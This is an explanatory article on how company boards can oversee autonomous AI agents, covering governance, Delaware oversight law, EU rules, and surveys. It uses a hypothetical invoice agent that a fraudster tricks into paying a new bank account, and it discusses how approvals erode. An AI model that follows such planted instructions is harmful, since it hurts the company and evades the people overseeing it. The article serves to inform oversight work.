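# Board Oversight of Autonomous AI: What Leaders Need to Know and How to Set Time-Horizon Thresholds

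## What does a board oversee, and what changes when an AI system acts on its own?

A company's board oversees AI by deciding how far the company may rely on AI systems and checking that managers keep to that decision. For years, most of these systems produced something for a person to use, such as a forecast or a credit score. Companies now also run AI agents, which change records, write to customers and spend money themselves. Directors therefore have to decide how much work, and what kind, an agent may do before a person checks it, much as they decide how much spending a regional manager may approve. One possible basis for this limit is the "time horizon", a measure of the length of task that an AI system can complete.

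### Board and management

The Cadbury Committee, which wrote Britain's first corporate governance code in 1992, defined governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled". It made boards responsible for that system and left shareholders to appoint the directors and auditors (text reproduced by the law firm White & Case, 2024). Management, meaning the chief executive and everyone below, runs the company day to day, which includes hiring people, signing contracts and choosing software. Some countries seat executives and outside directors on a single board, while others keep a supervisory board separate from the managers. Whatever the structure, the OECD says the board's main jobs are to guide strategy, monitor managers' performance and oversee risk management, all with independent judgement.

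Directors oversee a company by approving its strategy and large spending, and by setting its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the company may take. For example, a board might accept up to $50,000 a year in losses from payment mistakes, but no payments to a supplier under sanctions. Directors then read management's reports and ask questions about them. If the answers are bad enough, the board steps in by ordering an outside review, stopping a project or replacing the chief executive.

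Board oversight depends on the information directors receive. In *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) warn against "circular governance", where the people under oversight dictate its terms. This could happen with AI if the team that runs an agent also chooses which of its failures to report, because directors would then be relying on the team's assessment of itself.

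Boards hand detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who study a subject and report back. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the controls behind them, and some companies add a separate risk committee. Sandlin and colleagues would let either committee monitor AI risks closely, provided the full board still gets regular updates, such as a yearly report on all the company's risks. The consulting firm McKinsey, which interviewed directors from 75 boards, proposed in *The AI reckoning* that the full board handle big investments to spread AI across the company, while committees handle risk frameworks and major vendor reviews. Routine operational decisions would go to neither.

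Under that sorting, a director would probably never review a tool that helps the accounts department with invoices. That seems right as long as the tool only helps and does not act on its own.

### An agent that pays invoices

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A slightly narrower definition suits a board better: an AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, without a person directing each step.

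A wholesaler might receive 400 supplier invoices by email every working day and use an AI agent to check them. The agent opens each invoice, finds the purchase order, checks warehouse records to confirm that the goods arrived, and compares quantities and prices. If something doesn't match, it writes to the supplier and waits for a reply. It decides for itself which order to open and what to write. The wholesaler can use this agent in three ways.

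At first the agent only drafts payments. A clerk opens the invoice and the order, compares them, and types the payment into the bank's system. If the agent has read $1,500 as $15,000, the clerk has the original on the screen and will probably notice.

Next, the company lets the agent make each payment once the clerk approves it. The clerk now sees one line with the supplier's name, the amount and the words "matches order", next to a button. The clerk still makes the decision, but bases it on the agent's summary instead of reading the documents. With 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, a clerk who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each, and clicking the button would very likely become a habit.

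Finally, the agent pays on its own, and the approval disappears too. People can still find a wrong payment, but only after the money has gone, when they reconcile the bank account at the end of the month, a supplier complains, or an auditor happens to pick that invoice for a sample.

*Agentic AI* (Ahmed, 2025) describes the same progression in customer service, from a chatbot with scripted replies to an agent that studies a complaint, negotiates and authorises a refund without human involvement. Ahmed runs the responsible AI office at Infosys, a technology company that financially supports the National Association of Corporate Directors and provided the article to it as partner content. Infosys has an interest in boards feeling some urgency, but the invoice case supports the basic point independently. By the end of the progression, an ordinary software purchase has become a grant of spending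 authority. Companies usually write down who may spend how much, and a board that would insist on a signing limit for a new finance manager has the same reason to insist on one for an AI agent.

### Why quarterly reports come too late

A quarter has about 63 working days, so the wholesaler's agent makes about 25,000 payments between quarterly board meetings. If it gets 1% of them wrong, it will have made about 250 bad payments before any director reads about them.

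The pattern of errors matters more than the count, because an agent is likely to repeat the same mistake, while clerks make scattered ones. Suppose a fraudster writes in the name of a real supplier and asks the company to use a new bank account. A clerk who falls for this may lose a payment or two before a colleague says something. An agent that accepts the change will send every later payment for that supplier to the wrong account, and it may well fall for the same trick from the next fraudster. Sanatkumar (2026), in *IMHO*, an opinion piece by a director of ANZ Bank New Zealand and Meridian Energy, warns more generally that small failures compound at machine speed and that traditional controls may not be fast enough. Ahmed likewise thinks that periodic audits and after-the-fact review are inadequate for systems that take thousands of actions a day. Neither offers data on actual losses.

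A fair objection is that boards have never checked individual payments. The directors of a large bank meet a handful of times a year and oversee millions of automated transactions a day. They can do this because limits, alarms and reconciliations work at the speed of the transactions, and the directors' job is to ask whether those controls function. Quarterly oversight is tolerable when faster controls operate between meetings. In the invoice case, the clerk was one of those controls, and the company removed the clerk by changing a setting. If nobody put another control in the clerk's place, the quarterly report may look the same even though fewer controls support it.

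This is also why more frequent reporting only partly helps. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards ask for AI updates monthly, or even every two weeks. A monthly report would still cover more than 8,000 of the wholesaler's payments. Directors could learn from it promptly that the company had begun to use agents differently, but it would not stop a run of bad payments. McKinsey suggests settling in advance where a human must sign off, which incidents go to the board and how fast. That seems more useful for stopping bad payments. By McKinsey's account, only about 15% of boards receive any AI-related metrics.

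Oversight is also harder because companies often buy their agents, or the models inside them, from vendors. Sandlin and colleagues point out that such products can give different results on identical inputs, and that their performance can worsen as real data drift away from the training data. The vendor can also replace the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated length of software task that the model could complete about half the time rose from roughly five hours to roughly twelve, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours). So a board could approve an agent at one meeting based on a trial, and by the next be overseeing a different system under the same product name. The new model is probably better on average, but the old trial can't show whether it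 is better at noticing a suspicious change of bank account.

### Capability and permission

In the invoice case, the company changed its instructions and the access that came with them, but the model could have been identical at every stage. The word "autonomy" tends to blur what a system can do (its capability) with what the company allows it to do (its permission). A company that buys its agents has little influence over capability beyond its choice of product, but its board can set permission.

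Permission also tends to loosen without anyone senior deciding that it should. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages). Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble instead, and that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

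That view is reasonable for a programmer who has the agent's work on the screen and can undo most of it. It is much less reasonable for payments, because a transfer takes seconds, no one is watching, and the bank may not be able to get the money back. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample as irreversible, but nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and Claude did the classifying. The share in an accounts department could be very different.

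Anthropic also concluded that models can handle more autonomy than their users give them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". This gives directors only a weak case for loosening the rules, because the estimate of what models can handle comes from tests in which the model succeeds half the time and nothing real is at stake. Some of the gap presumably exists because users are being prudent.

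### Three quantities that people measure in hours

Much of the confusion about agents comes from using hours for different things.

- Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which testers predict that an AI system will succeed at a stated rate, which is 50% unless they give another. Example: Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours.
- Delegated task length is how long a task that a company hands to an agent would take a skilled person. Example: ten minutes to check and pay one invoice, or two days to untangle a year of disputed bills with one supplier.
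- Unattended running time is how long an agent works by the clock before a person looks at what it has done. Example: 62 hours, if the invoice agent runs from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning.

Time horizon describes an AI system's capability. The company decides how long a task to delegate to the system and how long to let it run unattended, whether or not it realizes it is making those decisions.

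A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the most common mistake is to read it as how long an agent runs. METR, the nonprofit that publishes these measurements, makes this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but in Anthropic's usage data the median Claude Code turn took 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

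Another mistake is to add small tasks together. If 400 invoices are waiting on Friday evening and each would take a person ten minutes, the agent does about 67 hours of human work over the weekend. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic the weekend's work is a ten-minute task done 400 times. Ten minutes is well below a time horizon of five hours, though even that comparison is loose because METR measures mostly software work. But the agent runs unattended for 62 hours, during which all 400 payments could go wrong in the same way. A board that limited only the length of each task would not reduce this risk.

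### How far agents had come by late 2026

The companies that build AI now give agents work that would take a person most of a day. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff delegated to them in October 2026 without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from staff choosing better what to delegate. METR found in its November update that agents continued to improve quickly on work a computer can check, but had weaker results on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Matching an invoice to an order is mostly checkable, while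 deciding whether an email about a new bank account is suspicious is closer to a judgement task.

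## What must directors and executives do by law?

In most countries, company law requires directors to make an honest effort to stay informed and to act on serious warnings, but lets them decide how. A few newer rules also require leaders or staff to learn something about the technology their company uses. Judges and legislators developed most of this law before companies had AI agents, so applying it to these agents takes some guesswork.

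### Delaware's duty of oversight

About two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts are the main source of American law on directors. For a long time, those courts required little of boards. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

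The *Caremark* case of 1996 set a higher standard for directors. Caremark, a health-care company, had made improper payments to doctors who sent it patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $260 million in all to governments and private insurers. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen, and Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that they consider adequate. He left the level of detail to the board's business judgement and accepted that no system would catch everything.

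Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed this idea in *Stone v. Ritter*. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* brief, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank already had reporting procedures, which an employee hadn't followed. The court also established the two ways directors can breach their duty. In the wording of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, they are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Lawyers call the second a red-flags claim because it usually involves warnings that the board ignored.

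*Stone* treated oversight as part of a director's duty of loyalty to the company, not the duty of care. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but it doesn't let them excuse disloyalty. A director can therefore be personally liable for damages over failed oversight, but only if the shareholder shows bad faith.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case go ahead over the board's oversight of food safety at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Three people had died after listeria spread through the company's plants. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule about when managers had to report problems. Blue Bell argued that government inspectors already visited its plants, but the court replied that satisfying inspectors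 did not mean the board had a system of its own. The court wrote that a board must at least "try" to set up reasonable monitoring of a compliance issue that is critical to the business. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations On Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), by the law firm Jones Day, argues that this "mission critical" category should stay fairly narrow, since Blue Bell had only one product and the outbreak nearly finished the company. The firm's interpretation fits the facts of the case.

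Executives owe the duty too. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own area, deal with red flags there and report them upward. An officer who gets credible information that the company is breaking the law elsewhere can't ignore it because another department is responsible. If the officer keeps quiet and the directors have no reason to suspect a problem, they may rely on the officer in good faith.

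The court nevertheless dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' whole suit about five weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

### Why most of these claims fail

An oversight claim is normally a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Because the right to sue belongs to the company, the board usually controls it. To get around the board, the shareholder must show that asking it to sue would be futile, for example because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder needs specific facts to show this, before a court would make the directors hand over their emails. Many of those facts come from board minutes and reports, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect.

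The shareholder must also show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence, which Delaware courts define as something close to recklessness, is not enough. Under the McDonald's ruling, a court will infer bad faith from a failure to respond to red flags only if the failure is "sustained, systematic, or striking."

A recent case against Boeing's directors failed on this point. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon. Shareholders alleged that directors and officers had ignored "dozens of alleged red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). But their own complaint described detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, and managers' responses to the problems. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13,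 2026. She agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, concludes that courts will not second-guess good-faith judgements about risk. Their firm represents Boeing and so has reason to read the decision broadly, but Skadden describes the outcome in much the same way.

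In 2021 the same court had allowed a claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on airplane safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. The main difference between the two cases was the written record of what the board had asked for and received.

Other claims have survived, including two that Reed Smith reports from September 2025. In one, the court found that the alleged conduct of leaders at Teligent, a bankrupt company, was "about as close to an utter failure" to set up a reporting system as it gets. The other concerned Regions Bank. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the bank received a complaint explaining why its overdraft practices were illegal, and settled it confidentially within two weeks.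 Federal investigators demanded information in September 2020, but the bank did not end the practices until July 2021. It later paid $141 million, the amount of the illegal charges, plus a $50 million penalty.

Surviving a motion to dismiss only means the case continues, and most such cases settle. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page describes a claim against Meta's leaders in July 2025 as perhaps the first involving a public company director to reach trial.

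### How an AI agent's failure might fit

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent accepts a fraudster's new bank details and sends $3 million before anyone notices. A shareholder's oversight claim would very likely fail, because the company lost money but did not break the law. Delaware courts give directors wide latitude over business risk, and Nelles and colleagues describe the Boeing decision as also distinguishing business risk from violations of law. Without a knowing violation of law, the shareholder would have to show that directors consciously disregarded clear warnings of serious harm to the company.

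A closer precedent is a 2021 case about cybersecurity (Troutman Pepper, 2021). Marriott shareholders argued that the board had failed to oversee data security at Starwood, a hotel chain Marriott had bought, before the company discovered a huge breach. The court dismissed the claim because the board had received regular reports on cybersecurity and the shareholders could not show that directors had knowingly let the company break the law. If an AI agent failed despite routine reports to the board, a court would probably dismiss a similar claim.

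The risk to directors is greater if the agent breaks a law that is central to the business. For example, an AI agent that decides claims for an insurer might reject valid ones on grounds that state law forbids. Handling claims is about as central to an insurer as food safety was to Blue Bell. If the directors had never asked for a report on how the agent decided claims, a shareholder could argue that they had no oversight system. If they had seen complaints rise for three quarters, heard from lawyers that the rejections were illegal, and kept the agent running because it saved money, the case would resemble Regions.

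The insurer's head of claims could face more legal risk than the board. That executive would see the complaints first, and under the McDonald's ruling an officer must deal with such warnings or report them upward.

Pointing to the vendor's safety tests probably would not help directors much if the board had done nothing else. Blue Bell's directors relied on government inspectors in a similar way. The tests would still be useful evidence if managers reported the results to the board alongside the company's own checks.

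This law leaves a gap because a board can make a very poor decision about an agent without acting in bad faith. It would be careless of the wholesaler's directors to let managers remove the clerk who approved payments and never ask what control took the clerk's place. But if nobody had warned them and payments had not been a legal problem before, Delaware law would probably not make them pay damages.

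No Delaware court has required boards to take an enterprise-level view of AI risk, though Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* sensibly recommends one, arguing that a patchwork of oversight at the operations level is not sufficient. *Marchand* gave directors "great discretion" to design systems that suit their companies. AI does not become mission critical just because a company uses it in many places. A board would do better to ask which of the company's AI agents could break a law whose violation could seriously harm the business.

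### No court had ruled on oversight of AI by May 2026

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim over a failure to manage AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026).

In the closest case, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from pooling customers' data to train AI. Law360's *Investor Appeals Vice Chancellor's Dismissal Of Suit For Lack Of Presuit Demand* (2024) reports that a judge dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to act would be futile, and that the shareholder appealed. The dismissal was about who had the right to sue, so it offers little guidance on how a board should oversee an AI system.

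In 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting AI as a working product when it is not (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026). The ruling is relevant to what directors let the company tell investors about its agents, but the case did not concern oversight.

### AI literacy under the EU AI Act

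The EU AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them in their work. It can also apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use what its system produces. Article 4 deals with AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to make informed use of AI and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

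Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but the EU has since weakened it. The original text required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", replaced this duty on July 27, 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI for them. The measures must take account of people's existing knowledge, the setting in which they use the system and the people it affects. Companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

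Companies still have a duty to make an effort on AI literacy. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* guidance says that companies should make sure people have a general understanding of AI and should consider the risks of each system in its setting. They do not need standard courses, outside certificates or an AI officer. But the agency advises them to record what they have done, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

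Article 4 does not mention boards. An executive who manages AI agents is presumably covered as staff, but an outside director who approves the budget and never uses the agents probably is not. A company could comply by training its accounts department without training its directors.

The Act places its duties and fines on providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, and has no separate penalty for their directors. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by four governance specialists, says the Act makes directors personally liable if oversight is lacking, but that liability would have to come from somewhere else, most likely the company law of the country concerned.

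### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that sorts job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in certain products. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

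The requirement for authority matters for agents. The clerk who had 72 seconds to approve each invoice might understand the software well, but could do little to oversee it without the power to pause it. Article 26(2) would not apply to that clerk, because paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list. It would apply if the same wholesaler used an agent to choose which job applicants to interview.

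The Digital Omnibus moved the start of these duties for deployers from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses, including hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

### DORA and NIS2 require directors to learn

Two other EU laws do what Article 4 does not and place a duty to learn on the board itself. Neither concerns AI specifically.

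The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes the "management body", meaning the board or its equivalent, ultimately responsible for managing the firm's information and communication technology (ICT) risk. Under Article 5(4), its members must keep up enough knowledge and skill "to understand and assess ICT risk" and its effect on the firm, including through regular training. The training must be proportionate to the risk, so a bank that moves its core systems to a new supplier should expect its directors to do more training than one that makes no changes.

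NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. EU countries must write its duties into their own laws. Under Article 20, those laws must require management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how it carries them out. Board members can be held liable if the organisation fails to comply. They must also take training in how to identify risks and judge how the organisation handles them. Countries need only encourage regular training for other employees.

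In July 2026 a separate proposal to amend NIS2 was still going through the EU's legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

DORA probably covers some AI agents already. An agent that moves money at a bank is part of the bank's information technology, so the bank's directors need to know enough to assess the risk. The wholesaler's directors have no such duty, even if the company uses the same agent. A legislator who wanted to require all boards to understand AI risk could copy DORA's Article 5(4) and change "ICT" to "AI".

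Directors can sit through a training course and forget it, and neither law requires an exam or a set number of hours. But mandatory annual training at least makes it harder for directors to claim that the subject is the technology department's responsibility.

### Australia and South Africa

Australian directors face a stricter standard than those in Delaware. The Corporations Act requires the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the director's position, and the securities regulator can take directors to court. In the Centro case of 2011, a board approved accounts that classed large short-term debts as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and auditors, and nobody suggested they were dishonest. The court still found they had breached their duty, because they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. On the same facts, a Delaware shareholder would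 have found it very hard to show bad faith.

*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), written by advisers at the law firm MinterEllison, applies these duties to agents. It says that an Australian company will generally be liable for what its AI systems do, even when no human explicitly instructed them. It suggests that boards agree on "bright lines", which are things an agent must never do alone, such as making irreversible payments above a set amount. Australian law does not require bright lines, but after a loss, a court might well ask why a reasonable board would not have set them.

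*AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports that Principle 10 of South Africa's King V governance code calls for clear accountability for the effects of AI, with human oversight and a means of overriding the system. The country's Companies Act separately requires directors to act in good faith and with reasonable care, skill and diligence.

Davison also covers a South African argument that directors may delegate their duties only to a person or a legal entity, and that AI is neither. The argument concerns directors who let AI make board decisions for them, for example by adopting a chatbot's recommendation on a takeover. It would not stop the wholesaler from using an agent to pay invoices, but the directors would still have to decide for themselves whether to allow this and under what controls.

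### State laws on frontier AI do not bind ordinary deployers

Three US states have passed laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. An ordinary company of any size that buys or uses an AI agent has no duties under them.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.
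- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*.
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the start of 2027 as well. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

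These laws can still help a company that uses agents. Its managers can read the vendor's published framework before signing a contract, and may eventually be able to ask about the audit. But both are of limited use because the laws focus on catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. A model that passes every such check could still make routine mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

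### What investors expect

Shareholders can pressure directors without going to court, mainly by voting against them. Many large investors take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings.

Glass Lewis, one of the two biggest proxy advisers, added a policy on AI oversight to its 2025 voting guidelines. It generally does not recommend votes against directors over AI unless something has gone wrong. If poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, it may recommend voting against the directors it finds responsible. Its main rival, Institutional Shareholder Services, has a broader policy of opposing directors after material failures of risk oversight, which could cover a serious failure by an AI agent.

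Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is one of the investors that set out their expectations in advance. Its view on responsible AI, published in 2023, asks boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and companies to be open about their systems and manage the risks. Investors' own views may soon matter more, because Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027 and help clients apply their own policies instead.

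This pressure is limited because shareholders rarely vote a director out. A policy that takes effect after material harm also does little to help a board decide what to allow beforehand.

### No rule sets a limit by task length

None of these laws, codes or investor policies limits the length of the tasks a company may give an AI agent. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, DORA and NIS2 apply by sector, and California's SB 53 applies based on a developer's computing power and revenue. SB 53 comes closest because it requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds.

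A board that wants a limit on task length will have to set its own. Doing so could help directors show that they made a good-faith effort at oversight, but it could also count against them if they ignore breaches. For example, a board might cap unsupervised tasks at two hours, then do nothing when three successive reports show agents working on eight-hour tasks. Breaking an internal limit is not in itself illegal, but if the agents went on to break the law, a shareholder could use the reports as evidence that the directors ignored red flags.

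## How much do directors and executives know about AI?

In Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, a survey from early 2025, two-thirds of directors and executives said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. Like most figures on the subject, this one is based on opinion. The best-known studies that link AI expertise on boards to better company results don't show that one causes the other.

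### Keeping up with peers who know little

A newer survey seems to point the other way. In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 351 CEOs and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, about three-quarters of them private. According to BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), the survey asked directors, "How would you assess the level of AI understanding in your current board position?" Of those who answered, 30% said they were ahead of most peers, 45% on pace, 23% behind some peers but learning, and 2% uncertain. BCG combined the first two groups and reported that 75% of directors thought they knew at least as much as their peers.

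BCG's 75% and Deloitte's two-thirds can both be true. BCG's directors rated themselves against other directors, so one who knows almost nothing can truthfully choose "on pace" if the others know almost nothing too. The shares who chose "ahead" (30%) and "behind" (23%) are also roughly balanced, as one would expect if everyone had rated themselves accurately.

BCG also found that 35% of the CEOs it surveyed thought their board "overestimates what AI can replace" instead of seeing where AI can help human experts. That figure combines the 32% who agreed and the 3% who strongly agreed in BCG's chart. BCG's report puts the share at "more than one-third", and Morrison (2026), in *Survey Highlights Growing Disconnect Between CEOs & Boards on AI*, also gives 35%. The description of the chart on BCG's web page gives 63%, which doesn't match the chart's values.

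Nearly 40% of the CEOs also said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy, and about 60% said their boards were rushing. One wished that directors would "stop watching the fake business news in the media". But CEOs are not neutral judges. They estimated that 35% of their own performance review depended on returns from AI, so a board with high expectations for AI makes their job harder. BCG did not publish comparable grades of CEOs by directors, although one director wished for a CEO with a stronger basic understanding of AI.

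BCG also suggests that directors who know less about AI want to move faster because they fear missing out. Its chart on this point covers only the directors who answered "uncertain", about five people (2% of 274), which is too few to support any conclusion.

### One finding with two names

Deloitte's two-thirds figure (66%) is also cited as a McKinsey finding. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* attributes it to "McKinsey's survey of directors". McKinsey used the number in *The AI reckoning*, but its footnote cites an article by Deloitte's researchers alongside a 2024 McKinsey board survey. McKinsey's wording and percentage match Deloitte's exactly, so both figures almost certainly come from the same survey.

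Deloitte surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, 84% of them directors and the rest executives. It published the answers but not the exact wording of the question about knowledge. In its previous survey, in mid-2024, 79% said their boards knew little or nothing about AI. Boards may well have learned something between the surveys, but a different mix of respondents could also explain part of the change.

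The survey is almost two years old, and Deloitte defined AI to include everything from machine learning to computer vision. A director who had followed the company's machine-learning sales forecasts could have reported some experience with AI without ever having thought about a system that pays suppliers on its own.

### More discussion, few new routines

Boards talk about AI more than they used to. The US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD, 2025) surveyed more than 200 directors of public companies and found that AI was a routine topic for over 60% of boards, more than double the share in 2023. Fewer boards discuss it at every meeting. In Deloitte's survey, 17% of respondents said theirs did. The consulting firm Protiviti asked a similar question in the last quarter of 2025 and reported a share of 26% in *The Board's AI Moment* (2026).

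Far fewer boards had changed how they work. NACD asked what steps boards had taken, and 146 people from public companies answered:

| Step taken by the board | Share |
|---|---|
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Checked where the company currently uses AI | 23% |
| Set up an AI education plan for directors | 18% |
| Set metrics for management's reports on AI | 6% |

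The third line is probably the most worrying for a company with agents, because a board can't limit agents it doesn't know about. The last line also changes how to read McKinsey's statement that about 15% of boards receive AI metrics. That figure comes from NACD's survey of private companies, where only 65 people answered the question, so 15% means ten people. Among public companies, the share was less than half as large.

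NACD's newer edition (2026), with 192 respondents, concentrates on strategy, risk and staffing, so the 2025 edition remains the better guide to how boards oversee AI. The newer edition's main result on AI, in NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026), is that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and other new technologies would affect their companies' plans for finding and developing staff.

In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 80% of non-executive directors considered their board's practices and structures inadequate for overseeing AI, according to CIO&Leader's *80% of non-executive directors believe current board practices and structures are inadequate*. Of those surveyed, 91% saw AI as an opportunity to create shareholder value rather than a risk.

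### Who teaches the board?

Most boards are trying to learn about AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, which the firm ran with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026. The respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who work with the board but usually don't sit on it. One question was what the board had done in the past six months "to enhance AI competence and fluency". Among public companies, 77% said managers had briefed the directors or run a session for them, 39% said directors had taken courses outside meetings, and 26% said directors had heard from outside experts. Only 4% had made AI competence a factor in evaluating the board or its members.

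So directors learn about AI mostly from the managers they oversee. A partner at BCG recommends going further and having the CEO personally lead a training session for the board. This is close to the "circular governance" that Sandlin and colleagues warn about. Boards should still take managers' briefings, because managers know the company's systems best. But if the wholesaler's finance chief decided to let the invoice agent pay without a clerk's approval, the directors should not rely on the finance chief alone to tell them whether that was safe.

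It also makes the executives' own knowledge more important, which the surveys cover even less well. Protiviti asked executives how they were improving their understanding of AI. The most common answer was independent learning, at 55%, followed by information about their industry and competitors, at 47%. Directors named independent learning just as often. These answers don't show what anyone learned, and an executive who studies competitors' announcements could still misjudge how often agents fail.

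### Using AI is not the same as overseeing it

Some surveys that seem to cover oversight measure directors' use of chatbots for their own board work. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* describes a 2026 survey of 104 directors of US public companies, run with the research arm of the software company Diligent. 82% said they had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers. OnBoard (2026), which sells board-meeting software, found that 92% of directors in its survey used AI for board work.

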